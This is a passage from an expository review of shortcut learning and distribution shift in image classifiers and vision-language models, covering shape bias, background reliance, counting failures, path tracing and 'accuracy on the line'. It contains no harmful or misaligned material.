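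The researchers showed each rat many randomly altered tripods to find out what it was using. They averaged the images the rat classified as the tripod and subtracted the average of the rest. In the resulting map, bright areas counted as evidence for the tripod and dark areas as evidence against it. All the rats used the lobes. The three successful rats also counted it as evidence against the tripod when something filled a small area where the two upper lobes met, as the T did. The other three rats' maps lacked this feature or had it in the wrong place.

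The maps predicted how well each rat would distinguish the tripod from the other objects, even though the researchers had made the maps from different images. The correlation between the six rats' predicted and measured performance was 0.83. With so few animals, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.98, but the missing feature explains the particular mistakes well.

The rats' accuracy reflected their strategies because the test included objects that a cruder rule would get wrong. A rat that used only the lobes could reject the car but not the T. If the researchers had tested only objects like the car, all six rats would have looked equally good. ImageNet's test set has few pictures that a cruder rule would get wrong, because its backgrounds mostly match its objects, as they do in training. A network can therefore raise its score by using the background more skilfully,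 which makes its strategy more complex but not more reliable.

Djurdjevic and colleagues also found that the rats kept largely the same strategy when the objects changed size or appeared only as outlines. In Muratore and colleagues' 2025 comparison, rats kept their strategy more consistently than a convolutional network did. An accuracy score does not measure how consistently a strategy relies on the same features.

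### Closer to people, or more reliable?

Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors make a model more predictable and so easier to trust. This is a good reason to want such errors when a person has to decide whether to rely on a model's answer.

The opposite is true when a model checks a person's work. Suppose an inspector and a model each miss 10% of faulty parts. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same part 1% of the time. If the model's errors are more human-like, with an error consistency of 0.44 as in the earlier worked example, this rises to 5%, so five times as many faulty parts get through.

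The human strategy is not always the best one either. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, most people kept using shape when another cue had become more reliable, so copying them would have made the networks less accurate on that task.

Shortcuts should be judged by how reliable they are, whether or not people would use the same rule. Distortions such as noise and blur test reliability only in part, because they make every cue harder to see, whereas a shortcut fails when the cue it relies on is missing or points to the wrong answer.

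The carton watermark described earlier is a more direct test, and accuracy on ordinary images predicted its results poorly. The MAE model was more accurate than the CLIP model on ordinary images, but adding the watermark raised the MAE model's accuracy on cartons almost twice as much as the CLIP model's.

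## Do vision-language models still take shortcuts?

Vision-language models take images and text together, and most follow one of two designs. CLIP, the best-known example of one design, has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which produces a list of numbers. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's numbers v with the numbers t for phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel":

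similarity = (v · t) / (|v| · |t|)

The phrase with the highest similarity is the answer, so CLIP can work with any list of labels without retraining.

Chatbots that accept pictures usually use the other design. An image encoder turns the picture into tokens, which are lists of numbers like those a large language model uses to represent words. The language model processes these tokens together with the user's question and writes an answer.

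The language model in a vision-language model adds a source of evidence that ordinary classifiers lack. For example, it has learned from text that dogs have four legs, and that expectation can act as a cue alongside those in the picture. Users can also ask the model to use a particular cue, which ordinary classifiers don't allow.

### Shape, texture and prompts

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, asked a range of vision-language models to assign each of the standard cue-conflict images to one of 16 categories. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, about 60% for a large CLIP model, and 96% for people. Vision-language models therefore classify these images by shape more often than by texture, but much less consistently than people do.

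The researchers attribute part of this to language, but their comparison of 11 models with the image encoders inside them suggests that most of it comes from the encoder. Shape bias differed significantly in only four cases, and in two of those the full model had the lower bias.

To test how much prompts could change shape bias, researchers asked models to identify either the shape or the texture, and also used a language model to search for more effective wording. The best prompts moved shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy. This range may be slightly too wide, because the search used the same images as the test. People are also hard to steer, as their shape bias fell only to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape.

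Two years later, *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to seven conflicts. Each test image combined different objects, for example by placing them side by side, partly covering one with the other, or blending the coarse patterns of one with the fine detail of the other. Another conflict placed the name of one object across a picture of a different one. The table shows how often people and one model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose each cue when asked a neutral question, and how often the model chose it when prompted to.

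| Cue | People, neutral question | Model, neutral question | Model, asked for this cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 51.2% | 53.3% | 100% |
| Written word | 32.5% | 12.0% | 98.5% |
| Pictured object | 67.5% | 88.0% | 96.5% |
| Foreground picture | 59.5% | 52.9% | 68.4% |
| Background picture | 40.5% | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Coarse patterns | 79.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fine detail | 20.5% | 44.2% | 58.2% |
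| Picture in the blue channel | 8.8% | 20.3% | 29.0% |

Prompts gave almost complete control over position and written text, some control over foreground and detail, and very little over colour. To find out why, the researchers trained linear classifiers to identify the conflicting objects from each model's internal activity. These classifiers reached 96–99% accuracy for position and written text, but at most 86% for foreground and background, 72% for coarse and fine patterns, and 49% for colour. Prompts cannot easily select a cue if the language model receives it in a form it can't use.

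The missing information was often still recoverable. In two models, the researchers left all the parameters unchanged and added 32 trained tokens to the image encoder's input. With these tokens, the models chose the requested foreground or background picture at least 96.9% of the time. However, the "background" here was a separate picture partly covered by another, so the experiment doesn't show whether a prompt or added tokens could make a model disregard the grass behind a cow.

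Giving the models five solved examples instead of an instruction hardly helped. When the answer in every example was based on the written word, the models described that rule correctly in at least 74% of their explanations but followed it on fewer than 40% of the test images.

Text in images was a known weakness of CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP models resisted spurious correlations better than linear classifiers, but coped much worse with such text and with ambiguous names such as "crane". In the newer models, this weakness depends strongly on size. When asked a neutral question, the smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the pictured object over the written word 29.4% of the time, and the largest did so 96.5% of the time. The InternVL3.5 family showed a similar rise, from 39.5% to 95.2%.

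### Do backgrounds still mislead CLIP?

CLIP was known for keeping its accuracy on altered versions of ImageNet. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) objected that those tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. They built a dataset called CounterAnimal to target CLIP's weaknesses.

They collected wildlife photographs from the website iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a small CLIP model on the photographs and kept the kinds of animal for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. For each kind, they put photographs with the background on which the model did best in an "easy" group and those with the background on which it did worst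 in a "hard" group. The easy group has 7,174 photographs and the hard group 5,926, covering 45 kinds of animal.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points |
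| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, filtered for quality | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 points |
| ConvNeXt, large | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 points |

Every CLIP model did worse on the hard group. Larger models and better-filtered training data reduced the drop, but adding more data alone did not reliably do so. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. That comparison is unfair to CLIP because the researchers chose the groups by looking for a CLIP model's failures. If they had used a ResNet-50 to choose the groups, the ResNet-50's drop would probably have been larger.

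The background may not be the only cause of the drop, since animals on an unusual background may also be further away, partly hidden or in a different pose. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used heatmaps to sort a CLIP model's errors by whether the influential regions lay on the animal or behind it. The model got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. By this count, the background explains about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. In most errors, the model confused similar species, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

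This estimate is probably too low, because when a jaguar and a cheetah look almost equally likely, a little evidence from the background can decide the answer even though the heatmap mostly highlights the animal. In a more controlled test, Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of surroundings. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with drops ranging from almost zero for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editing itself may have caused some of that loss.

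*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) provides further evidence that CounterAnimal measures more than reliance on backgrounds. Two strong CLIP models still had gaps of around 10% and 6% between the groups, even with a method that separates the object from its surroundings before classifying it. CLIP models do use backgrounds, but a drop on CounterAnimal is a poor measure of how much they rely on them.

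### Five-legged dogs

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' expectations could override what a picture clearly shows. They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" People checked the pictures and rejected poor or debatable ones. The table gives the average accuracy of five leading models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

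| Subject | Alteration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | A row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Logos | A different number of stripes, circles or other parts | 6.1% |
| Flags | A star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | A piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | Half of them changed to reverse the right answer | 50.9% (guessing: 50%) |

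The overall average was 17.05%, and 75.7% of the answers matched what a person would expect of the unaltered subject. All five models had scored 100% on unaltered pictures, which shows that they knew the subjects. It doesn't show that they could count, because a model that recognised a dog and answered "four" from memory would also have been right. Ordinary photographs of dogs don't reveal this shortcut, and neither does an in-distribution test.

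Several follow-up tests support the explanation that the models answered from memory instead of from the picture. Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.1% and more than halved the share of expected answers. Writing the subject's name on the image lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. On the leg-counting pictures, a linear classifier trained on the output of image encoders was right 95.3% of the time, so the output contained information about the extra leg that the language model did not use. Asking the models to double-check helped only slightly.

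Memory cannot explain all the failures, though. The researchers invented the patterned grids, so the models had no stored answers for them, but the models still did badly, often giving the number that would fit the surrounding pattern. Some pictures were also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under time pressure.

Expecting four legs is reasonable, as the odds method used earlier for backgrounds shows. Suppose experience favours four legs over five by 10,000 to 1, and a blurred picture favours five by 100 to 1. The combined odds still favour four by 100 to 1, so "four" is the sensible answer. If a sharp picture favours five by a million to 1, the combined odds favour five by 100 to 1. The models' mistake was to keep following the expectation when the picture was clear, and this makes their strategy rigid.

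Vo and colleagues also found that showing models examples of altered subjects did not help, but *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) argues that such examples can help. The paper also illustrates how hard these tests are to make, since only 110 of the 302 pictures generated for a counting task were clear enough to keep.

### Answering with no image at all

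A model's expectations can be strong enough that it answers without needing the picture. *Mirage* (Asadi et al., 2026) reports that leading models readily described images they had not been given, including medical findings, and reasoned about them in detail. The models also scored strikingly high on general and medical tests of image understanding without any images.

A vision-language model can score well on an image test without using the images if the wording of the questions gives away the answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and 60 can be answered from the wording. A model that never uses the images could get those 60 right and guess about 10 of the others correctly, for a score of about 70%. A high score on this test would therefore be weak evidence that a model can interpret images.

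When Asadi and colleagues told the models that there was no image and asked them to guess, the models' scores fell markedly. The questions were the same either way, so the models answered differently when the prompt implied that an image was present. A test without images therefore has to keep the usual instructions, or it will underestimate how much of the normal score models can achieve without the images.

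*Mirage Probes* (2026) applies the same idea to single answers by running a model on each question with and without its image. Matching answers are only a rough indicator that the model ignored the image, because a model that does use a photo of an ordinary dog will also give the answer it would have guessed without it.

### Following a line

Models can rely much less on memory when following a path, because nothing learned from text reveals where a newly drawn line goes. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six models on two path-following tasks in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*. In one, wires of the same colour connected numbered ports to components without crossing. The model had to start at a given port, list the coloured dots along its wire in order, and name the component at the end. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 76.7% of the 354 wires correct, followed by Kimi K3. GPT-5.4 scored 51.8%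 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 12.5%. In 40–54% of the errors, the model started on the right wire and then jumped to a nearby one.

The other task used a single spiral with eight dots, each a different colour. The researchers kept the line the same length but wound it more tightly, which brought neighbouring turns closer together. An answer counted as correct only if all eight colours were in the right order.

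| Observer | Loose spiral | Medium | Tight spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 91.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 69.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 50.3% | 8.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | 87.0% | 13.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.3% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On tight spirals, most of the models usually went wrong by jumping outward to the dot on the next turn. Doubling the image resolution did not substantially help.

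The researchers ran each model three times on the same images. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence in 41.7% to 74.3% of cases, depending on the model. Random answers would almost never match, since eight colours can appear in 40,320 orders, but some matches are expected because a model that follows most of the spiral and jumps once can produce only a small number of sequences. Still, the repetition shows that the image largely determines the error. Models also made the same kind of jump on many different spirals, which is better evidence of a general rule, such as moving to a nearby dot that looks like a plausible next step. This rule works only when the lines are far apart.

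Experiments on a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, support this account. The model traced a path correctly every time when the path was alone, 98% of the time with one similar path nearby, and 28% of the time with two. Putting other shapes in place of the nearby paths had little effect. A linear classifier also recovered less information about the path's next dot from the image encoder when other paths were present. This problem begins in the encoder, unlike the one with the five-legged animals, which lay mainly in the language model.

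Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on tight spirals by 55.5 points, but most of the other models gained little. The written reasoning suggests that models changed strategy depending on the spiral. On loose spirals, they described the line step by step, while on tight ones they tried to reconstruct the spiral's geometry, for instance by ordering the dots by their distance from an estimated centre. This is somewhat flexible, but a method that relies on a spiral's geometry would be useless on a metro map, where Hong and colleagues found similar jumps between lines. Written reasoning also may not accurately reflect what a model computed.

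### Predicting people's mistakes

Some developers now train vision-language models to choose quickly from a fixed set of options, without written reasoning. Such models might predict human errors better, since people in most of the experiments described so far also had to answer after a brief glance. *HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) tested this with two such models, Intern-Decision-4B and d1-3B, and the general models they were built from.

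The main measure was the average penalty for each human answer r to an image x:

penalty = −log p(r | x)

If a person calls a blurred bear a dog, a model that gave "dog" a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.1 gets 2.30. Hou trained the models on people's answers from the 2021 benchmark of altered images and then tested them on a separate experiment with 145 people.

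Before this training, the quick-choice models predicted people's answers better than the general models in all six comparisons, after an adjustment to make their confidence more realistic. After the training, their performance relative to the general models had worsened in 16 of 18 comparisons. They were clearly better in six, clearly worse in four, and not clearly different in eight. Their original advantage was therefore a poor predictor of which model would learn human choices best.

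Training on people's answers also had mixed results. In the new experiment, models trained on the correct labels usually predicted the full set of human answers better. But when a person was wrong, models trained on human answers named the same wrong category 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often, so they had learned a little about which mistakes people make.

### The models of autumn 2026

Several older failures have disappeared from at least the stronger vision-language models. They no longer have the heavy texture bias of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Athreya and Malladi's results showed that many name black silhouettes more accurately than people do. Large models also rarely mistake a written word for the pictured object when the question is neutral.

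Vision-language models now seem to answer from memory, against what the picture shows, much less often. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026 on questions with a strong expected answer. In the part of the study that cropped pictures, each model wrongly gave the expected answer on only two to four items, too few to test whether cropping would correct the mistake. GPT-5 had still failed on altered subjects like those of Vo and colleagues in 2025, so the models have probably improved. This does not establish that the newest models would count a dog's five legs correctly every time.

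Path following is harder to judge, because none of the six models Hong and colleagues tested is from the newest generation, and GPT-5.4 had already improved greatly with reasoning. Newer models do well on some other spatial tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests models on how a scene is arranged after something in it has moved. On real scenes, GPT-6 Astra answered 89.9% of the questions correctly when it had to work out the result itself, and 93.0% when it was shown a picture of the result.

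On simulated scenes, showing the models the picture of the result lowered GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 3.9 points and Claude Fable 5.1's from 56.6% to 51.7%. The simulated pictures may be hard to interpret, but an observer who used them well should not do better without them.

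## What happens to accuracy when the images change?

A model's reliance on a shortcut matters only if it causes mistakes, which depends on how the images it is used on differ from its training images.

### The same animals at new locations

Camera traps suit this question because each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. Heat or movement triggers the camera, so no photographer frames the picture. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained their classifier on images taken on even-numbered days at ten locations, then tested it on images from odd-numbered days at the same locations and on images from nine locations not used in training.

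Differences in season and species can explain little of the rise in errors from 19% to 41%, because alternating the days kept the seasons the same in training and testing, and the mix of species was similar at known and new locations. Difficult single frames cannot explain it either. The cameras took bursts of up to five pictures. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal and counted a burst as correct if the classifier got any frame right, the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations (12.1%) as at known ones (5.5%). Cropping removes most of the background but leaves differences in lighting, camera angle and flash, so the classifier may have relied on those too.

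The shift is larger when the camera is in a different region, where some of the species are also new. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy sometimes collapses in new regions. They recommend finding the animals with a general detector, then training a classifier on a small set of labelled local images.

### Two new tests for ImageNet models

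Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images, called ImageNetV2, by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. Accuracy was still about 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's from 56.5% to 44.0%.

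The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than the older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This suggests that the drop did not come from developers tuning their models to the original test images over the years, since the newest models would then have lost the most. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models regained their original accuracy almost exactly. A test score can therefore drop by more than ten points without any particular shortcut having failed.

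ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues also introduced in 2019, changed the images much more. This crowdsourced, test-only dataset shows objects in varied settings and positions. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), 113 of its categories match ImageNet classes, and its objects vary more in rotation, size and how much of them is hidden. Barbu and colleagues reported that accuracy dropped by about 40–45%.

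*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticizes testing the models on whole cluttered scenes when they were built to name a single object. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) cites a finding by Borji that much of the drop in accuracy disappears when the models are given the object alone. The background may have misled the models, or they may have correctly named something else in the picture, such as a lamp beside the chair, which would not be a shortcut.

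### Accuracy on the line

The stable ranking seen on ImageNetV2 is common across other shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on an in-distribution test. For many shifts, the points fell close to a rising straight line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. When this pattern holds, a model's in-distribution accuracy predicts its accuracy on the shifted images, though accuracy can still fall when the images change.

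The table shows how closely the models followed the line. An R² of 1 means that every model lies exactly on it.

| Training images | Shifted images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | A new test set built in the same way | 0.997 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, models first trained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 |
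| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images only moved it along the line. The line fit the camera-trap results much less closely, especially for models trained from scratch.

Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats the line:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy predicted by the line

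For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' line is

predicted accuracy = 1.11 × ordinary accuracy − 20.2

Suppose model A scores 75% on the original test and 68% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 1.11 × 75 − 20.2, or about 63%, so model A's effective robustness is 5 points. Model B scores 80% on the original test and 68.6% on ImageNetV2, exactly as predicted, so its effective robustness is 0. Model B is still slightly more accurate on the new images. Effective robustness measures whether a model loses less accuracy than others with similar scores on the original test, so the model with the higher value isn't necessarily the better one to use.

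A straight line fitted to the percentages works only over a limited range. The weakest model in the ImageNetV2 study scored 35.1% on the original test and 24.1% on the new one, where the formula predicts 18.8%. Miller and colleagues therefore convert accuracies with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which expresses them as positions on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2.

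They also offer a simple theory of why the line appears. Imagine two classes of images that differ by a fixed pattern plus random noise. A shift multiplies the strength of the pattern by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the classes apart or together in a random direction. Images have so many dimensions that a random direction will almost certainly have little to do with whatever a given linear classifier uses. That leaves

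Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy drops to about 82% and one with 95% drops to about 88%, so the better model stays ahead. But the theory assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned, which is false when a shortcut reverses.

One result suggests that dataset-specific cues cause part of the usual drop. When Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained models on CIFAR-10 without further training, the models lost less accuracy on the newer test set than the usual linear trend predicted. Models that were then trained on CIFAR-10 followed that trend, probably because they had learned patterns that hold slightly better in the original CIFAR-10 images than in the new ones. The models not trained on CIFAR-10 still lost some accuracy, so the new images were probably also harder for networks.

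### When a shortcut reverses

The cow and camel example shows how the line can slope downwards. Suppose that models differ only in how often they go by the background instead of the animal:

| How often the model uses the background | Ordinary images | Reversed images |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 90% |
| For a random half of the images | 92.5% | 47.5% |
| Always | 95% | 5% |

For each extra point a model scores on the ordinary test, it scores 17 points lower on the reversed one. If the new images kept the old link between animals and backgrounds, the same three models would score 90%, 92.5% and 95% on them too, and accuracy on the new images would rise with accuracy on the ordinary test.

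A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar example using colour and shape. The more strongly colour was linked to the label in the training data, the more the model relied on colour. When colour matched the label 98% of the time in training but only 2% in the test, the model's accuracy fell to 14%. A rule based only on shape stayed near 85% accuracy throughout.

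Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that accuracy on changed images can fall as accuracy on images like those used in training rises, outside simulations too. They think earlier studies missed this pattern because those studies compared different architectures, which often learn similar rules. Teney and colleagues instead trained many simple classifiers on the features of one network, with a penalty that pushed the classifiers to rely on different features. As the classifiers' accuracy on familiar images increased, their accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital first rose and then fell.

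They found a similar trade-off on the waterbird pictures, this time between different stages of training. Developers often stop training when ordinary accuracy peaks, and here that meant passing over versions of the network that coped better with the shift. Teney and colleagues link each pattern across models to a likely cause:

| Pattern across models | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Shifted accuracy rises with ordinary accuracy | The shift is mild |
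| Similar ordinary accuracy, very different shifted accuracy | Several rules fit the training data equally well |
| Shifted accuracy is low for every model | The shift is too severe for anything learned to carry over |
| No clear trend | Several rules fit, and some models have also learned the task less well |
| Shifted accuracy falls as ordinary accuracy rises | A cue that helped in training now misleads |

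### Do the standard tests contain a reversed shortcut?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark showing accuracy on the line does not test for harmful shortcuts. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a spurious correlation, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked show accuracy on the line. Many researchers have taken the pattern as a sign that shortcuts rarely do harm in practice, but results from these benchmarks cannot support that conclusion.

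This would also explain why ordinary training often scores as well on these benchmarks as methods designed to resist shortcuts. If the shortcut still works on the new images, avoiding it brings no benefit. *Spawrious* (2023) had already pointed out that a standard satellite benchmark uses test images taken several years after the training images, but does not reverse any correlation between the two sets.

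The argument is a convincing criticism of how researchers use these benchmarks, but the line is still useful. If the satellite images are typical of those a model will be given in the next few years, a rising line is good evidence that a more accurate model will do better on them, though it would be a mistake to expect the same where a correlation reverses.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to produce a falling line, so a falling line doesn't prove that a shortcut has reversed.

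An average can also hide a reversal that affects only some of the images. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches a benchmark for images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. In Beery and colleagues' camera-trap data, ordinary accuracy and accuracy at a new location had a correlation of 0.89 across models, but on about 1,000 of the new images, or 16%, the correlation was −0.77. These images tended to be infrared or to show partly hidden bobcats. The other new images looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

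A program that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the researchers measured the correlation on models that had not been used in the search. On the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The negative correlation shows that better models tend to do worse on the images the program found, but not by how much, and the researchers inferred the responsible cue by looking at the images.

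In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of new data. The figures don't support a claim that strong. The percentages are the sizes of the largest group of images in each benchmark with a correlation of about −0.3, which means better models had only a modest tendency to do worse on those images.

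### Equal scores, different failures

In the cases so far, the shortcut raised accuracy on images like those used in training. Training can also lead to several rules that are equally accurate on such images, and then nothing in the procedure favours the one that will still work when the images change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The star and moon task in the first section is a simple case, since location and shape each gave perfect answers on the training images.

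To measure the effect, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million images, but varied the seed only in the last stage of training. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The distortions are at their strongest setting.

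| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied across copies of ResNet-50 more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The small differences in accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which copies would be most accurate on distorted ones, and a copy that did well on one type of distortion did not reliably do well on another.

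A developer who replaced one copy of ResNet-50 with another would see almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet, even though the two copies gave different answers to 51% of the images. On ordinary images from the same classes, they gave different answers to 25%.

These results are compatible with accuracy on the line. The line is fitted across models whose ordinary accuracies range widely, so a scatter of two or three points is hardly visible. The line doesn't help in choosing between copies that all score 75.9%. The scatter can also be far larger. On the tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital.

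### Are the new images really new?

The distortions in that table come from ImageNet-C, which was for years the standard test of how well models handle noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage. It was a fair test of models trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are mostly clean. But training sets of billions of web images include many blurred, snowy and badly compressed pictures, so a high score no longer shows that a model trained on such a set can handle unfamiliar kinds of images.

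Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) support this point in *LAION-C*. They easily found web pictures that resembled the ImageNet-C distortions, and recent models' scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off. ImageNet-C was also closer to the web collection LAION than their own new test was (about 40 versus about 70 on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images).

The new test, LAION-C, applies six highly artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories. The table gives the average accuracy of one very large CLIP-based model, which scored 99.8% on the undistorted photographs. The last column compares the best model tested with the best of 19 people.

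| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Accuracy of one model | Best model against best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from tiles, each a small picture of similar colour | 45.2% | Similar |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it in bent vertical strokes | 51.2% | Similar |
| Glitched | Shifts horizontal strips and colours sideways | 69.8% | Similar |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with circles, squares and stars | 64.4% | Model far better |
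| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other images | 24.6% | Model far better |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes neighbouring squares lighter or darker | 88.2% | Model far better |

The distorted pictures still contain the information needed for an answer, since the same model scored between 67.4% and 97.8% on the six types of distortion after training on distorted pictures. People still did better than every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. The test was also difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but both date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

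The comparison with people is limited because people saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds, and the best model may have differed between distortions. Agreement between the models' errors and people's errors remained low to moderate, as in the experiments described earlier.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models no longer depend on a single strategy that fails when one cue is distorted. Their results fit this, but LAION-C is a weak test for shortcuts. The photographs keep their usual backgrounds, and the researchers think models probably use whatever background remains visible. Relying on the background could therefore raise a model's score on this robustness test. Mosaic tiles and stickers add misleading detail, but none of the six distortions puts an object against an unusual background, such as a cow on a beach.

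### What a test score supports

A model's in-distribution score is good evidence of how it will do on more images from the same source. The score can also be used to predict which of two models will do better on changed images, if their scores clearly differ and earlier tests have shown that models with higher in-distribution scores tend to do better under that kind of change. Finding out how far accuracy will fall requires testing the model on the changed images.

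A shortcut is harmless as long as its cue stays reliable. In the cow and camel example, classifying by the background is more accurate than classifying by the animal wherever more than 90% of the animals stand in their usual surroundings. Images from a camera that stays in the same field may meet that condition for years.

When the link between a shortcut and the correct label weakens or disappears, relying on the shortcut causes more errors. This is likely at a new camera location, where the backgrounds the model learned no longer help identify the species. Errors can double, but the model usually remains much better than guessing because it also uses the animal.

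Accuracy falls sharply when the link between the cue and the label reverses, because the model then does worse the more it relies on the cue. The link can reverse for a small group of images while average accuracy hardly changes. Suppose a rancher sets up cameras to find cattle that have strayed into the desert, and 20 of 1,000 pictures show a cow on sand. If the other 980 show animals on their usual backgrounds, a model that goes only by the background will be 98% accurate but miss every stray.

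## What have shortcuts done in medical imaging?

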